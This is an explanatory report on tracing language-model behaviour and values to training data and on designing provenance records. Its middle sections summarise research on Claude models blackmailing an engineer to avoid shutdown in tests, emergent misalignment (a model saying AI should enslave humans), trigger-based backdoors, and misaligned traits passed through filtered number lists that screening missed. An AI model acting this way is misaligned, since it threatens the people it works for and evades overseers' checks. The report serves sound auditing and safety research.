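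P(next token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

In the five-word corpus "the river and the wall", "river" and "wall" each follow "the" once, so counting gives each a 50% probability of coming next after "the". Izzo used infini-gram's index to calculate such probabilities from the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, and compared them with the models' predictions. For 20% of the contexts tested, the two differed by at most 0.0056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The match generally improved with larger models and more training.

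Izzo deliberately balanced the sample between short and long contexts and between rare and common ones, so the 20% is not a share of ordinary text. Every context also had to appear in the corpus, which rules out most new questions from users. A close match is a simple explanation that an auditor with the corpus can check, but it doesn't prove cause. Izzo also found that, for the smallest model, separate training runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus counts, so a small influence score for such a model could easily be noise.

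In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced parts of a model, rather than its answers, to training data. They studied induction heads, components that make "B" more likely after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. They replaced the query loss in the influence formula with a measure of how well the head does this, and calculated gradients only for that head's parameters.

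They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Blocking learning from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' appearance. Repeating those samples made the heads appear sooner, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive code or markup, which makes sense for a component that detects repetition.

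The heads eventually became about equally strong either way. The samples affected when the ability appeared, but the model didn't need them to acquire it. An auditor who asked which documents "caused" this ability would get a misleading list, because much of the corpus could have taught it. Chen and colleagues also ran the method on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the results, without retraining.

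### Models designed for attribution

Developers could also build models whose predictions are easier to trace. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe one such design, called PRISM. A standard model turns its final internal state into scores for every possible next token. PRISM first splits that state into a few "prototypes", each of which represents a cluster of similar contexts from the training data, plus a remainder:

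token scores = W·r + Σ aᵢ(W·pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it, r is the remainder, and W converts each part into token scores. Because these scores are added together, an auditor can see how much each prototype contributed to a word and look up the training passages closest to that prototype. A developer can also turn off a prototype to suppress a behaviour without retraining.

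The team trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. On standard tests, these beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. Attribution was about 500 times faster than with earlier methods that used the same amount of memory. Most of the team had ties to Guide Labs, a company that works on interpretable models and has a commercial interest in the result.

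PRISM makes the last step of a prediction easy to read, but most of the network is an ordinary transformer. The prototypes don't show which documents trained the earlier layers to produce the internal state. A prototype also points to a group of similar passages rather than one document, and the remainder can carry information that no prototype explains. Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an existing model, but the results were clearer when they trained the whole model with prototypes from the start. The design therefore offers limited help with models already in use.

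### What developers would have to provide

The more closely a method follows the training run, the more it requires from the developer:

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Main computing work |
|---|---|---|
| Text search, such as BM25 | Training data | Indexing the corpus |
| EK-FAC and LoRIF | Training data and final model | Gradients for every document scored, and a curvature estimate |
| TrackStar | The same, plus optimiser state for its standard form | The same, with projected gradients |
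| SOURCE | Training data and several checkpoints | A curvature estimate for each checkpoint |
| MAGIC and AdamW-based tracing | Training data, exact batches in order, learning rates, optimiser settings and state, and saved checkpoints or the means to repeat the run | Working back through the whole run |
| Counterfactual retraining | Training data, code, settings and starting parameters | At least one new run for each change, and more to average out chance |
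| PRISM | Training data and a model with this design | Looking up the passages nearest to each prototype |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The optimiser state holds AdamW's running averages, which developers need only while training continues. If they then delete this state and their record of the batch order, an auditor can't use the most accurate methods without repeating the training run. Companies that release a model's weights often publish only the final checkpoint, so outsiders can use these methods on their own fine-tuning of the model but not on its pretraining.

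Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, examined what an outsider can do without the trained model. They considered five situations:

- The outsider knows the general type of network and can query the model.
- The outsider knows the type of network but can't query the model.
- The outsider can query the model but doesn't know its type.
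- The outsider has no access to the model and no details of its design.
- The outsider knows the full design but can't afford to train a model.

In the first two cases, the outsider can train a stand-in of the same type on the same data and calculate scores from the stand-in. This worked fairly well even when the stand-in was a different size. Stand-ins of a different type failed, even when the team trained them to imitate the target's answers. A developer could therefore make attribution much easier by disclosing its model's architecture, which reveals less than releasing the model.

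Zhang and colleagues calculated attribution scores from untrained networks and found that they still carried some information. Using untrained networks could save money, but the result also suggests that the scores partly measure how similarly any network of that type processes two examples. An auditor could use an untrained network as a baseline to see how much the trained model adds.

In all five situations, the outsider has the complete training data. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption partly by citing the EU's disclosure rules, but the public summary under those rules contains no documents and may name only a few sources. An outsider who has only the summary of a commercial model's training data has no documents to score, even with full access to the model's weights.

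## Can a model's values be traced to their sources?

Values are harder to trace than facts. If a single answer from a model gives the height of a flood wall as 3 metres, an auditor can look for documents that contain this figure. To identify a value, the auditor has to examine many answers, and the value may come from millions of documents that never state it. Post-training can then strengthen or reverse it. Yu and colleagues found that attribution methods perform poorly even when 50 documents contain the same fact, so most researchers who study values change a whole group of training texts and measure the effect on the resulting models.

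### Turning a value into a number

An auditor first needs a measurement that other people can repeat. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic as the average stance of its answers:

v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ]

Here x is a question on topic T, y is the model's answer, and s is a stance (support, neutral or oppose). The team took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer expressed each stance. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

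Suppose the five answers to one question get support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.6, and averaging such means over all 50 questions gives the model's support for the topic. A model that leans slightly towards support on every question can have the same average, 0.6, as one that firmly supports 30 of the positions and firmly opposes the other 20. Only the first has a stable value in the ordinary sense, so an auditor should also look at how widely the scores vary across questions.

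Models are also sensitive to wording. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used 239 statements from online tools that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement in six versions, including a negation, combined each version with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers per combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with both a statement and its negation scores near 0 on their scale from −1 to 1, because it has no consistent position to trace.

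### Pretraining on texts about AI

Pretraining corpora contain novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers suspect that models learn from such texts how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Their training data differed only in the text about AI.

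They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful. In one scenario, an AI must decide whether to make its successor secretly loyal to itself. The team asked every question in eight formats, which included swapping the order of the answers. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

| Training data | Questions used to write the added documents | Held-out questions |
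|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The team used other models to write the added documents, with thousands for each question in the first column, so that column partly tests how well a model recalls those documents. The held-out questions are a fairer test. The documents about good behaviour still had a large effect on these, while those about bad behaviour had none.

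Each result comes from a single training run, and the team's error bars cover only the differences between question formats. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%, but it could explain much of the rise to 51%. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including neutral and favourable ones about AI, so the filtered model's result does not show that hostile portrayals were the cause.

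All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with the bad documents now also did better than the ordinary model. An auditor who tested only the finished models would have concluded that documents about misbehaving AI make a model safer.

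OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, then taught both to reason, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in that study. In most of the chat tests they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a copy that had seen neither set. When the models had to carry out tasks, OpenAI found no significant difference on average.

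OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion in the main experiment by Tice and colleagues. The smaller amount is probably not the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens added late in training. The more worrying possibility for an auditor is that multiple-choice questions poorly predict what a model does in practice. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the topic of good and bad behaviour more prominent for the model, and that later training can build on this.

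### Why Claude models resorted to blackmail

Developers sometimes have to trace a bad behaviour in their own models to its source. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training on other tasks might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining.

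The team thinks the blackmail was largely due to a gap between Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats, and the test scenarios, in which the model acted on its own with tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied only to that character. When the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefits of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

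This shows that such documents can reduce blackmail, but it doesn't show what caused the blackmail, because good stories could lower the rate even if bad stories had not raised it. Kutasov and colleagues believe the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not retrain it without science fiction. They also cite improved behaviour during reinforcement learning as evidence against the other two explanations. However, that run used only tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it reveals little about the side effects of training on other tasks.

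Their experiments also show that a description of a dataset's subject can reveal little about how the data will affect a model. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical in scenarios much like the test. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they used similar scenarios and the same decisions, but with answers that explained the ethical reasons. An auditor reading a summary of the two datasets would probably have thought them interchangeable.

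A value may have more than one source. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first trained on documents about different sets of rules. The result depends on both the documents and the fine-tuning, so the value can't be traced to either one alone.

### Political text and political positions

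Politics is a natural test case because both training documents and model answers can lean left or right. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B and used language models to classify the documents. About 6% of the documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining mix leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets, with ratios ranging from 1.7 to 6.3. The ratio was highest in a dataset that Olmo 3's developers used for post-training, although that dataset contained less political text overall.

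For eight policy issues, the team compared the balance of opinion in the documents with the positions in the models' answers. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

Ceron and colleagues say that this correlation is not evidence of cause. It is even harder to interpret because the political positions in the pretraining corpora they chose correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, although the corpora do not overlap. A model's answers would therefore probably match a corpus it never saw almost as well as its own. The correlation between a model's answers and its corpus is what one would expect if models absorb the politics of their training data, but an auditor can't use it to work out which data was responsible.

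Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, went further by changing the data. They had a collection of Chinese newspaper articles that the government had scripted, and took Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its training data. They gave separate copies additional pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
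- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date
- random web pages that excluded both

All the copies then received the same English post-training. The team asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared each answer with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the answers were more favourable to the Chinese government. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with the matched articles, which serve as a control, suggests that the scripted wording has an effect beyond that of the events in the news.

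The team can't say how closely this resembles the training of commercial models. They did find that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, and that GPT-3.5's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English about 75% of the time, though other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute to that gap. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* has a similar limitation. It compares finished models from different countries and finds differences that suggest a role for state intervention, but it can't rule out that training data and engineering choices also contributed.

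Waight and colleagues also searched for state media in CulturaX, a public corpus based partly on Common Crawl. They matched 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, to scripted or state-selected articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A list of top domains, which the EU template requires for crawled data, would miss most of this influence.

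### When post-training changes a value

Bhatia and colleagues repeatedly measured the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models (3 to 8 billion parameters) during post-training. For the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, they tried two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and ChatGPT) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers).

Training on WildChat and Alpaca gave the same model different positions on immigration. With WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer from the smallest Llama model rose by 0.38, and most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, neutrality hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's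 neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a model's apparent neutrality on immigration could come from an older model, even though nobody chose WildChat for its politics.

The next stage is preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues report that two standard datasets changed values very little at this stage, because both answers in a pair usually take the same position and differ mainly in style. This somewhat understates the effect, since in one case support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had changed support for immigration.

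They then wrote 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When the answer supporting immigration was always preferred, support for immigration rose by 0.53 with one common training algorithm, 0.15 with another and not at all with a third. An auditor who had the complete dataset but didn't know the algorithm could not have predicted the result.

Reinforcement learning can also change values broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios improved its results on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. In this kind of training the model learns from its own attempts, so a value may come from the rule for scoring answers rather than from any document.

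### Emergent misalignment

So far, the training texts have had some visible connection to the value, but Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case with no obvious connection in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, or praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the same questions. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the rate was about 50%.

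The team called this emergent misalignment and used several controls to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code alone does not cause it. Training on the same insecure code did not produce it either when the user had explicitly asked for such code, for instance to teach a class about security. Because only the request differed between the two insecure-code datasets, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. On this account, a harmful answer to an innocent request suggests a malicious assistant, and the model then behaves like one in other contexts.

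A provenance record that described this dataset as "6,000 programming examples" would be accurate, but it would give an auditor no reason to worry about the model's views on human freedom. Scanning the code for flaws would help, but the auditor would need the full conversations to distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

A survey of a model's values can also miss emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained some models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. These models would look normal in a survey that didn't include the trigger.

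### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could find something wrong with the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference through data that lacked even this clue. They told GPT-4.1 nano (the "teacher") that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer in the wrong format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano (the "student") on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls had no comparable effect.

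The same thing happened with misalignment. The team made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers that were not misaligned. In another test, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The team removed 56% of this material because the answer was wrong or another model flagged it as suspicious. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

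Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It worked reliably only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass a preference to each other, apparently because they share a starting point, but most other mismatched pairs could not. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

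The team also proved that a small amount of imitation pulls a student towards its teacher. In simplified form, suppose both start with the same parameters and the teacher's training then moves its parameters by a small step Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the imitated data depend on its parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

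Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The two steps therefore never point in opposing directions, whatever the data is about. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and outputs their sum. The teacher's training raises the first parameter by 3 and lowers the second by 1, so its output rises by 2. A student that copies this output raises both parameters by 1. This moves the second parameter the wrong way, but the overall step still points partly towards the teacher's, since 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2 is positive. The proof covers only small steps, and it doesn't guarantee that the effect will be large enough to notice.

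It isn't clear how common the effect is. With open models, Cloud and colleagues found that preferences for some animals transferred and others did not, for reasons they can't explain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. If that is right, ordinary pretraining may be less susceptible. However, Cloud and colleagues also saw a similar effect in a small image classifier, which suggests that it doesn't require LoRA.

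Describing the data's topic doesn't help here, because the topic really is numbers. Reading the data doesn't help either, since the researchers inspected common outputs by hand and tried AI classifiers, and neither method reliably found a trace of the trait. A record of which model wrote the data, and which base model that model was built on, would help. If the teacher and student share a base model, an auditor knows to test the teacher for unwanted traits. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations track where models and data come from. In the owl experiment, the teacher's name would not be enough, because the teacher was an ordinary GPT-4.1 nano with one extra instruction.

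### How little data can matter

A tiny share of the training data can shape a model's values. Tice and colleagues added documents that made up about 1% of the training tokens, and the EU template doesn't require developers to name a public dataset that small. Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few hundred documents can implant a behaviour in a model.

Screening data and measuring its proportions offer limited protection. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that the effect of harmful data depends on the other data around it. An auditor therefore can't assume that a small or apparently clean source is unimportant, or that a harmful source will have the same effect in every corpus.

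### Searching for the responsible examples

Researchers have also tried to find the individual examples behind a value. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of about 45% on unrelated questions. They scored every example with influence functions, using the model's harmful and harmless answers to 44 questions as the target. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each test:

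| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores are clearly informative, and they did better in this test than WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the examples that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the worst advice did not necessarily do the most damage.

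But many examples across the dataset contribute to the misalignment. Removing the 1,180 most influential examples left most of it in place, and a model trained on only the least influential examples still became misaligned. A random 5% of the data was enough to produce roughly the full effect. A list of the "responsible" examples would therefore be misleading, as it would be for the induction heads that Chen and colleagues traced.

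The list would also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen and Llama models and found that scores from one model were somewhat useful for another but worked best on the model that produced them. An auditor who used an open model as a stand-in for a commercial one would get only a rough ranking.

*Concept Influence* (2026) takes a similar approach to two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). It ranks the examples in four fine-tuning datasets and checks the ranking by retraining. It finds that some examples within a single category, such as bad medical advice, have more effect than others. Both studies used a few thousand examples that researchers had chosen to produce undesirable behavior. In a pretraining corpus, the relevant texts would be scattered among billions of others.

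### Which claims an auditor could test

People make many kinds of claim about where a model's values come from, and the practical ones to test concern groups of data:

| Claim | Possible test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about AI affect how the model behaves as an assistant | Pretrain with and without them, then apply the same post-training | Large effects at 6.9 billion parameters, but little transfer to realistic tests in a larger model |
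| State-scripted news makes answers more favourable to a government | Train copies on scripted and matched unscripted news | Supported for Llama 2 13B |
| The corpus gave the model its political leaning | Retrain with a different political balance | Correlation only |
| Synthetic data passed on a trait of the model that wrote it | Have a model without the trait answer the same prompts, then retrain | Supported for fine-tuning when the models share a base |
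| One article gave the model its view of immigration | Retrain without the article | Effect probably too small to separate from chance |

To make such a test convincing, the auditor has to choose in advance how to measure the value and keep everything else the same, including the amount of data. The auditor should repeat the runs to allow for chance and measure the value before and after post-training, since Tice and colleagues saw one effect change direction between the two.

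These tests can be affordable on small models. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $40,000 at the rate Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. A large commercial model would cost far more, and OpenAI's results show that findings from a small model may not hold for a large one. In practice, only the developer of a frontier model could run the decisive test on it.

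The auditor also has to find the whole group. Waight and colleagues could compare scripted and unscripted news only because earlier research had traced individual articles to government scripts. Most copies of the scripted articles in CulturaX were on sites that gave no sign of the articles' origin, so removing government and news sites from the corpus would have left most of the scripted text in place.

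## What should a provenance record for a training run contain?

A good provenance record would help auditors find groups of related texts, such as copies of state-scripted news articles. It would also show what the developer did to those texts and how much of them the model was trained on. The record needs three layers, which cover the individual documents, the steps that changed the corpus, and the training run.

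*From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 papers on dataset documentation tools, finds that toolmakers tend to offer overly general tools that grew out of their own needs. To avoid asking for everything, the specification below includes a field only if an auditor could not answer a plausible question without it.

| Layer | Field | Question an auditor could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
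| Document | Identifier | Which training batches contained this text? |
| Document | Source (URL or supplier) | Whose website or archive did the text come from? |
| Document | Capture time | Did the crawler copy the council's page before or after the correction? |
| Document | Hashes of the captured file and the extracted text | Does the auditor's copy match what the model trained on? |
| Document | Licence, and where the developer found it | Did the copyright holder grant these terms? |
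| Document | Generating model and its instructions, if synthetic | Could the text have passed on another model's traits? |
| Transformation | Crawler's rules for choosing pages | Why are some sites missing even before filtering? |
| Transformation | Code version, software environment and settings | Does the filter give the same result when an outsider reruns it? |
| Transformation | Rule that removed each rejected document | Did the filters remove some topics or dialects more than others? |
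| Transformation | Other copies of the text, and the rule for keeping one | Who else published it, and when did it first appear? |
| Transformation | Reason for each decision | Did the developer consider alternatives or know about side effects? |
| Run | Mixture weights | What share of training came from each source? |
| Run | Repetitions | How many times did the model see this document? |
| Run | Order of the data | What did the model see just before a behaviour appeared? |
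| Run | Checkpoints and optimiser state | When did the behaviour appear, and which examples contributed to it? |
| Run | Post-training data, algorithm and scoring rules | Did a value come from pretraining or from later training? |

An auditor may need even those fields that look excessive. For example, a copy of the post-training data would not be enough without a record of the training algorithm, because Bhatia and colleagues found that the data's effect can depend on the algorithm.

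Parts of the document layer already exist. The Stack v2 is a public collection of source code from the Software Heritage archive. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, each file has identifiers calculated from its content that lead back to the original repository, its history and its authors. Each file also has its commit dates and any licences that a scanner detected. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists each document's identifier, licence, creation date, title and creator where known, but no content hash or capture time.

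### How much storage the record needs

Suppose a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens and the average document has 1,000 tokens, which makes 15 billion documents. This average is realistic for web text. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) presents a multilingual web corpus of 11 billion documents that average 1,187 tokens. If a token takes up about 4 bytes, the sizes are as follows:

| Item | Bytes per document | Total |
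|---|---|---|
| Text | 4,000 | 60 TB |
| SHA-256 hash | 32 | 480 GB |
| Other metadata, such as URL, capture time and licence | 200 | 3 TB |
| Position in the training order | 8 | 120 GB |

The record for these documents would therefore take about 3.6 TB, or 6% as much space as the text. A second hash for the original page would add 480 GB. The percentage is lower for collections of longer documents. Common Corpus's scientific documents average about 14,600 tokens, compared with 760 for its web pages.

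Shorter hashes would save little and cause errors. *CCNet* (2019), which describes a system for cleaning Common Crawl, identifies paragraphs by 8-byte hashes. Among 15 billion different documents, about six pairs would, on average, share an 8-byte hash by chance. With 32 bytes, the chance of even one shared hash is negligible.

Records of rejected documents take up more space because there are more of them. At 232 bytes per record, the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3 started with would need about 59 TB. But Common Crawl already stores the URL, time and digest of each capture, so a developer could store one byte for each document's outcome, in the same order as the archive's index, with a different number for each filter. This would take 253 GB, though it would depend on the archive staying online.

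Checkpoints can take up more space than the training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) released thousands of them for models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and logs. At 2 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the largest model takes 64 GB, so a thousand take 64 TB. Storing AdamW's two running averages at 4 bytes per number would add 256 GB to each checkpoint. A developer might reasonably keep the running averages for only some checkpoints, but should decide this before training starts.

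### Why effort and lost history cost more

A developer that can afford to store 60 TB of text can afford another 4 TB, but people's time is harder to find, especially after a project has ended. Padovani and colleagues report that developers often build datasets through repeated, improvised changes and then lose track of the changes, so a later attempt to rebuild the dataset gives a slightly different result. Orr and Crawford interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* and also found limited resources, a reliance on shortcuts, and mixed feelings about who is accountable for a dataset.

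Some of the history can't be recovered later. If a team extracts the text of billions of pages and throws away the URLs, it can search the old snapshots for matching text, but a press release that appeared on 40 websites will match all 40, so the team can't tell which site its copy came from. The licence notice on a page may also have changed since the crawl. Even a well-known corpus can become partly unavailable. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) used a different corpus from earlier work because the Pile had lost some sections over copyright, which ruled out a direct comparison.

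Planning the record before collecting the data takes much less work than planning it afterward. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, designed its metadata before collecting any documents, with help from linguists and computer scientists. It records some details once for a whole file and others for each text. This saves work and space, since a publisher's contract may cover a million articles.

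Keeping this information may also benefit developers. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that including metadata such as URLs during pretraining gave a modest but consistent improvement on news text, because a web address often indicates which country a page is about. The experiments were small, and a developer could train with URLs without keeping a proper provenance record. Still, a team that wants this benefit has a reason to keep metadata with the text.

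### One text with many origins

When several websites publish the same text, the record should list all of them. Deduplication cut Olmo 3's filtered web collection to a quarter of its size, so each text had four captures on average. In the example above, storing 200 bytes for every capture would raise the metadata from 3 TB to 12 TB. Idahl and colleagues have shown with their German academic corpus that developers can keep a summary of every capture. A developer who considers this too much to store should at least record the number of copies, the earliest capture and the rule for choosing which copy to keep.

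The rule for choosing which copy of a page to keep can change what the record appears to show. *CCAligned* (2019) kept the longest text for each URL, reducing 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. If a page changed several times, its longest version may be neither the first nor the latest. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the most recently crawled copy instead, and fewer than 20% of pages collected around 2020 survived. A text from 2020 could therefore carry a 2023 date, leading an auditor to think it was newer than it is.

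CCNet's deduplication rule could remove a correction. Before comparing paragraphs, CCNet converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and accents, and replaces numbers with 0. "The flood wall is 2 metres high." and "The flood wall is 3 metres high." both become "the flood wall is 0 metres high", so CCNet treats them as the same paragraph. This is sensible for removing page footers that differ only in a date, but the record should include a hash of the original paragraph so that an auditor can tell which figure was kept.

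A "deduplicated" corpus can still contain many copies of the same text. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that most developers remove duplicates within each source separately, which leaves duplicates across sources in place. HPLT 3.0 deduplicates most languages across the whole corpus, but to save computing time it deduplicates English, Russian and Chinese only within each crawl. An English page could therefore appear once for every crawl that captured it. The record needs to include the number of copies, because they have much the same effect as deliberately repeating a document.

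URLs can't replace hashes for this purpose. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that repeated URLs were roughly a tenth as common as repeated texts in the corpora it examined. URLs can also be wrong. The most common "URL" in one LAION dataset was the word "UNLIKELY", which appeared 33,142 times, probably because of a software error that a simple format check would have caught.

A written description of a deduplication rule may also be ambiguous. The Japanese team used MinHash, a common method that calculates many short fingerprints for each document and sorts them into r groups of b fingerprints. Two documents count as duplicates if all the fingerprints match in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

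P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

The article reports settings of b = 20 and r = 40, and a 92.5% chance of detecting documents with a similarity of 0.9. The formula gives 99.4% for those settings, and 92.5% if r is 20 instead. Readers can't tell from the article whether the setting or the percentage is wrong. The settings file from the actual run would show which, so the record should include that file as well as a description.

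### Synthetic data

The source of synthetic text is a model and its instructions. The record should give the exact model version, its base model, the full instructions, any documents the model worked from, and the rules for selecting its answers. The full instructions matter because a single extra instruction was enough to create the teacher model's preference for owls in Cloud and colleagues' experiment.

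Developers also use models to rewrite web pages in a clearer style. The record for a rewritten page should include both the original page and the model, so that the council can find out that the developer used its page and an auditor looking for another model's influence can find the text.

Many web pages now contain unlabeled model-generated text. Kandpal and colleagues could exclude model-generated examples from a small collection of task datasets because the Data Provenance Initiative had already annotated those datasets by hand. Nobody has done this for billions of web pages, so the record has to allow "unknown" as an answer to whether a model wrote the text. An early capture date would help, since a page that a crawler saved in 2015 almost certainly has a human author. This is another reason to keep the earliest date when removing duplicates.

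### Should the record include reasons?

Orr (*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026) argues that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Even a full list of documents would not show how a company's crawler selected pages to visit. The reasons behind a developer's choices determine whose data is used and who is harmed when something goes wrong. Orr also criticises existing documentation for making a messy process look orderly in hindsight, which hides the points at which the developer could have chosen differently.

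Ettinger and colleagues give an example in Olmo 3 of a reason that an auditor could not infer from the data. They kept most data resembling test exercises out of the first stage of pretraining, partly because it has an outsized effect on test results and could distort their comparisons of other sources. Someone who saw only the mixture weights might have thought they considered this data unimportant.

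The reply to Orr is that nobody can test a stated reason without seeing the contents. The purpose of C4's word filter was fairly obvious, but Dodge and colleagues had to recreate the removed pages to find out how unevenly it affected different dialects. A sincere statement that the filter removed offensive pages would have left this out. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* similarly argues for direct access to datasets, which lets researchers examine whether a developer's risk-reduction measures work.

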